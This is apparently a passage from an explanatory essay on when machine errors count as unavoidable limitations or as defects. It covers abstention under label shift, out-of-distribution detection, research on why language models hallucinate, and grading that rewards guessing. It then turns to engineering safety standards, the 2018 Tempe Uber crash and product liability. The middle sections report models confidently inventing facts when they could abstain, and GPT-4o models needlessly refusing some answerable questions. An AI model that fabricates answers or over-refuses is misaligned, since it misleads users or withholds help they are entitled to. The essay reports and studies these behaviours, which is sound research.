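On the farm, a system that has to answer can't get its error rate below 20%. Abstaining avoids those errors and incurs half the loss of answering "cow" every time. So the same error can be a limitation if the system must answer but an avoidable mistake if it may abstain.

The table also shows that abstaining at the right time depends on noticing the shift. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), Chow's rule needs only the correct side of the threshold for each probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is a little too strict in requiring exactly right probabilities, which it notes are never available in practice. If *c* is 0.2, for example, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. But on the farm the classifier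 gives "horse" 0.95 when the true figure is 0.20, which is on the other side of the threshold. Developers can't fix this by tuning the threshold on old data, because such thresholds don't adapt to an unknown change in the label mix, as *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) warns.

But a system can allow for a shift it hasn't detected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has moved the camera to a farm like this one. The probability that a silhouette is a horse is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, which is below 0.9, so the classifier should abstain. The same would be true if the chance of a move were anything above about 7%. The drawback is that the classifier also gives no answers at dusk in the training region until there is evidence that the camera is still there.

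Daylight pictures could show this. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it suddenly finds pneumonia in 5% of patients, and since the detector is the same, the patients must have changed. They prove that under label shift, the mix of answers changes if and only if the mix of labels does, provided that the training data include every class and the classifier distinguishes the classes well enough. If half the pictures come from daylight, the share of "horse" answers would fall from 97.5% in the training region to 60% on the farm. A monitor could detect that fall and switch the classifier to abstaining at dusk.

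### Recognising what the training data left out

If a deer walks past the camera at noon, neither "horse" nor "cow" is right, and the best response is to abstain. Spotting such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a learner can learn to do this from examples of the known classes alone. They call the task learnable if, in every situation in a stated set, the learner's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as its training data grow.

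The task isn't learnable when new things can look exactly like known ones. Suppose deer have the same silhouette at dusk as horses and cows. If deer make up 10% of the silhouettes, it is better to accept them all as known animals, and if deer make up 90%, it is better to flag them all as new. The training data contain no deer in either case, so the learner has no basis for choosing.

Fang and colleagues prove that the task can be unlearnable even when no new input coincides with a known one. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap might be a horse in an unusual pose or a new kind of animal. For standard fully connected networks, the task is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, so a guarantee that requires examples of most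 of them has little practical value.

Fang and colleagues get better results under stronger assumptions. They show that if the training data could have come from only finitely many distributions and the inputs are bounded, whether detection can be learned depends on whether a single rule can be nearly the best both for the known classes and for every set of new classes that might accompany them. They conclude that detection is feasible for pictures that clearly differ from the training pictures in content and style, but that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

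Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They assume that new inputs lie at least some minimum distance from known ones. If that distance is 0.1, any input closer than 0.1 to a training example must belong to a known class, and the learner can flag everything else. With more training examples, fewer known inputs are flagged by mistake. If the known inputs also lie within a bounded region, the number of examples needed can be calculated in advance. Without the minimum distance or some other assumption, a lack of overlap between known and new inputs isn't enough for the learner to tell them apart.

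Many practical detectors check whether a classifier is uncertain, or whether its internal values are far from those for the training pictures, and neither check measures novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common detector based on distance ranked a dog as stranger than a known picture only about 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The training task didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network hadn't learned them. A dog in plain view is clearly not a cat, so the failure to abstain came from this gap in the training task rather than from a limitation.

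Detectors based on uncertainty make a different mistake, flagging inputs that are ambiguous but not new. If horses and cows were equally common in the training region, such a detector would flag every silhouette, even though the classifier had seen thousands of them. Even a perfect novelty detector would flag nothing on the cattle farm.

It may therefore be better to predict errors than novelty. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats the decision to abstain as a statistical test of whether the model's answer is right or wrong, and reports better results than earlier methods under covariate shift and with new classes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes abstention as a way around the theorems showing that no learner can handle every shift, and the learners that reject shifted data use it this way.

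### Why language models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. A model that has never seen the date can get it right only by luck, but the prompt allowed this one to abstain.

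Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and are valid, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. We can turn any language model into a classifier for this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

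share of false output ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. More exactly, δ is the difference between the share of the training text that the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of error separately. The model gives every falsehood that the classifier accepts a probability above 1/|*E*|, so if the classifier accepts many falsehoods, the model must produce falsehoods often. If the classifier rejects a large share of valid statements, a calibrated model must put a similar share of its output on statements that the classifier rejects. Rejected valid statements can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, so the rest of that share is false. The bound has a factor of 2 because valid and false statements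 each make up half the test.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, and 1/365 is less than 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It therefore classifies false statements correctly and valid ones incorrectly, for a misclassification rate of 0.5. Since δ is zero here, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's answers must be false. The actual share is 364/365, also 99.7%.

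For facts that follow no pattern, we can estimate from the training text how much a model will get wrong. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, about 20% of further birthday facts would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and a calibrated model will make up dates for about as many. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate, with a correction for sample size that reduces the guaranteed 20% to about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

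This makes some falsehoods unavoidable for a calibrated model that has only been through pretraining, but not for language systems in general. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers using a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never state a falsehood, though it would be poor at imitating text.

Not all false statements are due to missing facts, either. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contains everything needed to answer it. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

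#### Objections to the theory

The proof needs a clear division between valid statements and errors. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory defines a fact as whatever the source documents could contain. *Innovation* (2026) explains that under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, so a true statement could count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper allows any division into valid statements and errors, but it assumes all the training text is valid. Real text contains errors, which would probably make the results worse.

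The estimate based on facts seen once also assumes that one fact gives no clue to another. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model can often infer the language someone speaks from where they live. For facts like that, the estimate may be far too high.

Kalai and colleagues also leave out ambiguous questions. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. The question doesn't show which kind the user means, so the model is in much the same position as the dusk classifier. Unlike the classifier, though, the model can ask the user.

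### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more useful, and they could teach it to abstain at this stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

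Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, the guessing model scores 76 and the abstaining model 70. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*, which is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *t*. With a target of 0.5, each wrong answer loses one point, so the guessing model's score falls to 52 while the abstaining model's stays at 70.

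The incentive to guess varies widely between tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument for guessing holds strictly for multiple-choice questions but is weaker for open ones. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while a blind guess at a birthday earns less than 0.003 points. The paper also describes a more direct pressure from training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, where a model is rewarded only for the right number and never for declining. The argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how many of a model's false statements they cause.

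Some experiments have changed the reward instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, with a method that gives a short answer full marks if it is right or expresses uncertainty. Before this training, the model rarely abstained.

| Test | Accuracy on the questions it answered, before | Share of questions it abstained on, after | Accuracy on the questions it answered, after |
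|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 22.3% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 49.4% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

Assuming the model answered every PopQA question before the training, the training led it to give up about 4 correct answers per 100 questions and avoid about 51 wrong ones. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy at 22.3% on the questions it still answered. The model therefore had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but mostly didn't use it before the training. Unless the training created that information, many of the earlier errors weren't limitations. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

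A model can also abstain too often. In a small test of 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed three older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then gave no unsupported answers, but they also declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how much an unnecessary "I don't know" harms the user.

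The reason a model abstains also matters. *I-CALM* (2026) separates research on questions that have no supported answer from research on facts a model lacks. If a question has no supported answer, an ideal observer would abstain too. If the model lacks a fact, answering "I don't know" avoids a false statement, but a search or better training data could supply the answer.

### Errors predicted from the training task

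In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted some of language models' errors from the task the models were trained on. They compared this to predicting an animal's abilities from the way it lives. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds each year, do better on tests of spatial memory than related scrub jays, which depend less on stored food. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even where the right answer doesn't depend on likelihood.

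They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. These are some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% (the answer is a likely word sequence) | 13% (the answer is an unlikely one) |
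| Reverse the order of some words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% (the usual variant) | 23% (a rare variant) |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

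This resembles the slow-motion illusions of Weiss and colleagues, in which the prior counts for more when the measurement is noisy. Suppose GPT-4's decoding is unreliable and favours the right sentence over a more ordinary one by only 10 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common, it is the more probable answer, by 10 to 1. But the unreliability is in the model, and the cipher text determines the answer exactly. An ideal observer would ignore how common the sentence is, so the error isn't a limitation.

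GPT-4 could also have found a reason to abstain. The fifth word of the cipher text has seven letters, but "prepared" has eight, so simply comparing their lengths would have shown that the answer was wrong.

McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction and left the later stages of training for future work. Their figures come from 2023 models and don't measure the error rates of the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters suggests how written reasoning might help. A model that decodes one letter at a time relies less on guessing the whole sentence, although its mistakes may still tend toward likely text.

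### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or abstains. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku works internally. A forum post about a related experiment, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, summarizes the study as finding that the model refuses by default and that internal features that respond to known names suppress the refusal.

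Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Strengthening one kind of feature could make the model refuse questions about people and things it knew, and strengthening another could make it invent details about unknown ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the features in the pretrained model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. *Do I Know This Entity?* suggests that the later training put an existing mechanism to a new use.

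A familiar name is a reasonable but imperfect cue that a model can answer a question correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each invented one. A published researcher's name probably appears often in training text, and his dissertation title much less often. The models may have answered because the name was familiar, even though they had not learned the title, but nobody has tested this explanation.

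Suppose a model can recall the requested fact for 90% of questions about familiar names, and the penalty for abstaining is 0.2. Answering whenever the name is familiar then follows Chow's rule. If users start asking about dissertation titles, and the model can recall only 30% of those, the same policy makes 70% of its answers wrong, even though nothing inside the model has changed, as with the dusk classifier on the farm.

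So the misfire is better described as the normal operation of a heuristic than as a malfunction, and is close to what Matthen calls normal misperception. The researchers' interventions came closer to causing a malfunction, since they made the model depart from how it normally works.

But a heuristic can still be a defect if a better one was available. The forum post reports that Gemma, when working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that the familiar-name mechanism also operated on this false belief. The mechanism apparently responds to whether a name is familiar, regardless of whether the associated facts are accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity also carries signals about the accuracy of its statements. If developers can connect those signals to the decision to abstain, they can prevent many false answers about familiar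 names.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

In people, a hallucination is an experience of something that isn't there, and doctors often look for an illness or a drug as the cause. Calling a model's false statement a hallucination therefore suggests that the model is malfunctioning. Kalai and colleagues use the term but note that the model's error differs fundamentally from the human experience.

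Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the term "hallucination". They argue that ChatGPT produces true and false statements by the same process, so the false ones don't show that anything has gone wrong. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt, as quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, says that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do, and may even say something true. Hicks and colleagues argue that this describes a program that is designed to produce convincing text and can't care about truth.

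These terms classify the same statements differently. The table compares Frankfurt's term, as Hicks and colleagues apply it, with two technical definitions of "hallucination".

| Statement by a model | A plausible falsehood? | Absent from the source documents? | Bullshit, according to Hicks and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthday, correctly recalled | No | No | Yes |
| A birthday guessed correctly by luck | No | Yes | Yes |
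| A popular myth repeated from a website | Yes | No | Yes |
| An invented dissertation title | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hicks and colleagues are right that a model can make a false statement without malfunctioning. An intact model with the same weights produces all four of these statements. But their preferred word, "bullshit", applies to every row, so it can't help a user tell a recalled birthday from an invented title. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent. Frankfurt defines bullshit as involving an attempt to deceive, and it is doubtful that a language model attempts to deceive.

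Using the same process for right and wrong answers also doesn't show that a system is indifferent to truth. Human vision uses the same process to see a white cup in shadow correctly and to see a heap of coal as too pale, but we don't conclude that vision has nothing to do with how things are. The process in language models also isn't the same in every detail, since Ferrando and colleagues found internal differences between known and unknown names. Qwen3-8B could use such differences without caring about truth. After its reward changed, it abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

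## How engineers and courts decide what counts as a defect

In engineering and law, how people classify a wrong output can determine which safety rules apply to a product and who pays when it injures someone, whereas little depends on whether people call a chatbot's false statement a hallucination.

### Fault, error and failure

Many computer engineers use a vocabulary that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004).

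- A **failure** is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, meaning service that carries out the system's function.
- An **error** is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error.

Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus in a formula for braking on slopes. The wrong sign is a fault that stays dormant until the car drives downhill. The wrong number that then appears in memory is an error, and braking too late is a failure. A classifier's false label, which in ordinary speech is an error, is a failure in this vocabulary.

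Other engineers use "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the meanings of these words vary between standards. It follows a standard vocabulary in which an error can be a person's mistaken action, and a fault is the form that an error takes in the software.

When the dusk classifier calls a cow on the farm "horse", the failure is obvious but the fault is hard to identify, because no line of code is wrong. The fault might be that the training pictures came from one region, that the specification left out other places, or that somebody moved the camera. Avižienis and colleagues' categories can cover all three. They count omissions in the description of a system's surroundings as faults, and they describe external faults that do harm only because the system has an internal vulnerability. Moving the camera could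 be the external fault, and the rule "silhouette means horse" could be the vulnerability. Choosing among these candidates means deciding what someone should have done differently.

The vocabulary fits worse in the training region, where no repair to the rule would reduce the 5% error rate. Avižienis and colleagues also define a dependability failure, which occurs when a system's failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. If a 5% error rate is acceptable, the classifier has a dependability failure on the farm but not in the training region.

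Engineers also judge failure against a system's function, even when the written specification describes that function badly. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail, and engineers accept that judgments of failure can be "subjective and disputable".

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) treats learned and programmed software as more alike. It acknowledges that faults in a training set are unusual, but argues that they cause the same kind of failure as other software faults, an incorrect output for some input. This similarity is a good reason to use existing methods to work out how a wrong output would affect a car, but it doesn't help to decide how many wrong outputs are acceptable from a classifier whose developers know it will produce some.

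### Standards for cars in which nothing has failed

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, people's exposure to it and how controllable it is. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are.

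A car can also be dangerous when everything in it works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards in systems without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Its examples include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly. It notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

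The standard calls the underlying problems functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two types, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. An insufficiency may do no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) defines as a combination of circumstances that makes a component produce a hazardously wrong output. For the dusk classifier, a triggering condition would be a cow in poor light.

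A limitation can be a hazard under ISO 21448 even if nobody could have built a better classifier. Developers must still reduce the risk to a reasonable level, and the standard's measures include restricting the function and handing control to a person.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), insufficiencies should not be treated as faults under ISO 21448 because they need different measures. The paper's criticisms are that engineers must now keep two frameworks consistent, and that the standard is vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance requirement for each component.

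An example with invented numbers shows why that step is difficult. Suppose a car may hit at most one pedestrian in 100 million encounters, and a separate emergency brake prevents 99% of the collisions that its main perception system would cause. The perception system may then miss one pedestrian in a million. If someone switches off the emergency brake, the perception system causes 100 times the permitted number of collisions, although its error rate hasn't changed. The calculation also assumes that darkness or rain doesn't make both systems fail at once.

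ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It covers risks from systematic errors, random hardware errors and insufficient outputs of AI components. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says developers should derive safety requirements partly from the insufficiencies they discover in use and a definition of the possible inputs. A definition that listed only pictures would not cover a change in the mix of animals.

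*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that existing standards don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### The death in Tempe

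On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour.

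| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
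| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and so had no history of her movement. If the new label was "other", the system treated her as stationary, and if it was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system could predict that she would follow the lane.

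The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In one passage, the NTSB gives this as a reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian. But the NTSB's description of the software suggests that the omission mainly affected the predicted path. The system could recognise pedestrians anywhere, but it assigned them the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from someone's speed if it had kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

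The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in emergencies, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking could still prevent a collision, which was no longer possible.

The information needed to avoid the crash had been available earlier. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let deceleration increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at 44 miles per hour needs about 41 metres to stop. When the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres away, and the sensors had been tracking her for three seconds. An observer who kept her positions from those three seconds could have worked out that she was crossing, so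 the wrong prediction was not a limitation.

#### The people who were supposed to watch

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and taking no measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

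Uber's system also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while it was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the outcome, but a British research centre got a similar result with a crash dummy on a test track.

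Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. The crash therefore involved an uncommon case that the system's developers had good reason to expect there, rather than a move to an unfamiliar place.

#### The crash under each standard

In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the wrong predicted path was an error in the system's state, and driving into the woman was the failure. Discarding her earlier positions and leaving out mid-road crossings were faults. The one-second delay resembles what they call a deliberate nonmalicious fault. Such faults usually come from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after a failure.

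ISO 26262 is of little use here, because the system reported no failures and mostly did what its design specified. The crash fits ISO 21448 much better. The missing provision for crossings was an insufficiency of specification, and the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could include an inattentive operator.

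If a learned model produced the changing labels, they would count as output insufficiencies under ISO/PAS 8800. The decision to discard earlier positions looks like ordinary software design, but it caused the changing labels to lead to a fatal error. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both appeared after the crash and apply to production vehicles rather than prototypes, so none of this means that Uber broke them.

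### A reasonable alternative design

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is an influential summary of US law on compensation for harm from products. Courts can depart from it, and some states instead judge a design by what ordinary consumers would expect.

Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. This is close to malfunction in the strict sense. Every copy of a model matches the original, so this test raises the same difficulty as the argument that software cannot malfunction. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. Missing instructions or warnings can also make a product defective.

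Suppose the dusk classifier controls a road sign that lights up for cows. At dusk the classifier labels a cow "horse", the sign stays dark, and a driver hits the cow. The driver could propose an alternative design in which the sign lights up for any large animal. That design would work with the same classifier, so the driver doesn't have to show that a better classifier was possible.

Foreseeability matters because it affects how much an alternative design is worth. Suppose the change costs $50 per camera and prevents an average of $10,000 in injuries for each camera used where cattle are common. If the maker could expect one camera in ten to end up in such a place, the change saves an average of $1,000 per camera. If the chance were one in a million, it would save one cent. A court weighs similar considerations but need not do the calculation.

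Alternative designs for the car in Tempe are easy to name, such as keeping an object's earlier positions or leaving the factory-fitted automatic braking on. Uber reported that its software of September 2018 would have braked more than four seconds before impact in a simulation of the crash. That software came six months after the crash, so it doesn't prove what was possible in March, but keeping a record of an object's positions required no scientific discovery. Uber had not sold the car, however, so a claim against the company would more naturally have rested on negligence than on product liability. The NTSB, which investigated the crash, does not assign blame, and a US statute bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

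An official comment to the Restatement allows that a design may be so dangerous and of so little use that it is defective even without a reasonable alternative. The maker of such a product could not defend it by proving that nothing better was feasible, because the product should not have been sold at all.

Two recent US cases have applied product liability to AI. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that Tesla was one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver was using Tesla's driver-assistance system and had looked away from the road to find his phone. The claimants argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using the system on roads it was not designed for. As in Tempe, blaming an inattentive human did not rule out blaming the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot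 app could count as a product in claims about defects in its design. Neither the jury's verdict nor the trial judge's early ruling binds other courts.

### The safety that people may expect

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to turn it into national law, so no court has yet applied it.

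Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence or describe a better design. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

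Continued learning would matter if the road sign's classifier kept adjusting itself on each farm. One copy might learn to output "horse" more often and become less safe than when the farmer bought it. If the change came from software that the manufacturer still controlled, the manufacturer could not escape liability just by showing that the copy was safe when sold.

The directive covers injuries, some property damage and some data loss. A driver who hit the cow could have a claim. A farmer whose only complaint was a wrong count of the herd would need another basis for a claim, such as the sales contract.

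A manufacturer has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the same defence in the 1985 rules depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the usual practice in the industry. Member states can restrict the defence for some products.

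This defence depends on whether a defect could be discovered, while the claim about feasible algorithms is about whether an error could be avoided. The makers of the dusk classifier know that horses and cows have the same silhouette, and anyone could have discovered this, so the defence wouldn't apply even if no algorithm could tell the animals apart.

### Where infeasibility and foreseeability come apart

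| Test | What it turns on | Is it enough that no feasible algorithm would have done better? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Whether the remaining risk is reasonable | No. The developer can restrict the function or add a safeguard |
| Restatement, design | Whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks | Usually only if no other change to the product would have helped either |
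| Restatement, warnings | Whether reasonable warnings would have reduced foreseeable risks | No |
| EU directive, defect | What safety people are entitled to expect | No, although it may affect what they can expect |
| EU directive, defence | Whether anyone could have discovered the defect | No. Someone may know of a defect that nobody can fix |

These tests compare whole products, not just algorithms that run on the builder's chosen hardware, so it is harder for a builder to excuse errors by pointing to limits it chose itself.

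An error can be foreseeable but not feasible to remove, like the classifier's mistakes at dusk, which the builder can address with a warning or a different sign. Other errors are easy to remove but impossible to foresee. Suppose a new material in car paint, invented after a system's release, makes some cars invisible to its sensors, and changing one setting fixes this. The fix was technically possible before the release, but nobody had a reason to make it. Blaming the builder for the first accident would be unfair, but the builder would be responsible for later ones if it learned of the problem and did nothing.

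### Errors too strange to foresee

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that some errors of learned models are impossible to anticipate in practice. They call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people wouldn't notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find the model's answer radically wrong. The panda misclassified as a gibbon is one of their examples, but strange errors also occur with ordinary, unaltered photographs.

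One explanation for why people can't predict a network's wrong answers is that people and networks order categories differently. A person who misidentifies a hippopotamus might call it an elephant, but a network's next most probable label might have nothing to do with animals. People also can't predict when an error will occur, because they can't see what triggers it.

Ignorance usually doesn't excuse someone who neglected to find out. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that this principle doesn't apply to strange errors, because without a general theory of why they happen, no investigation would have revealed them. They recommend ways of compensating victims that don't require finding someone to blame.

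Strange errors also make error rates a poor guide to harm. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a medical AI that gets 990 right. Suppose an ordinary mistake does one unit of harm, and two of the AI's ten mistakes are strange and do 30 units each. The AI then does 68 units of harm and the oncologist 50, although the AI makes a fifth as many mistakes.

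One reply is that a builder can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a similar question in 1995, after a mineral water bottle burst and injured a child. The manufacturer could not have found the hairline crack in that particular bottle, but the court rejected its defence based on the state of knowledge because manufacturers knew that such cracks occurred. Developers have known since at least 2014 that image classifiers sometimes make wild mistakes, so a court could apply the same reasoning to those mistakes.

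Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept much of this. They hold builders responsible for ordinary errors that testing could have revealed, and for taking into account that strange errors happen. Their argument therefore excuses a builder for failing to predict a particular strange error, but not for releasing a system with no protection against such errors. The NTSB took a similar view of Uber. It accepted that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, but concluded that developers should anticipate such limitations and add layers of protection. The errors in Tempe weren't strange, since "bicycle" is a reasonable label for a person pushing one.

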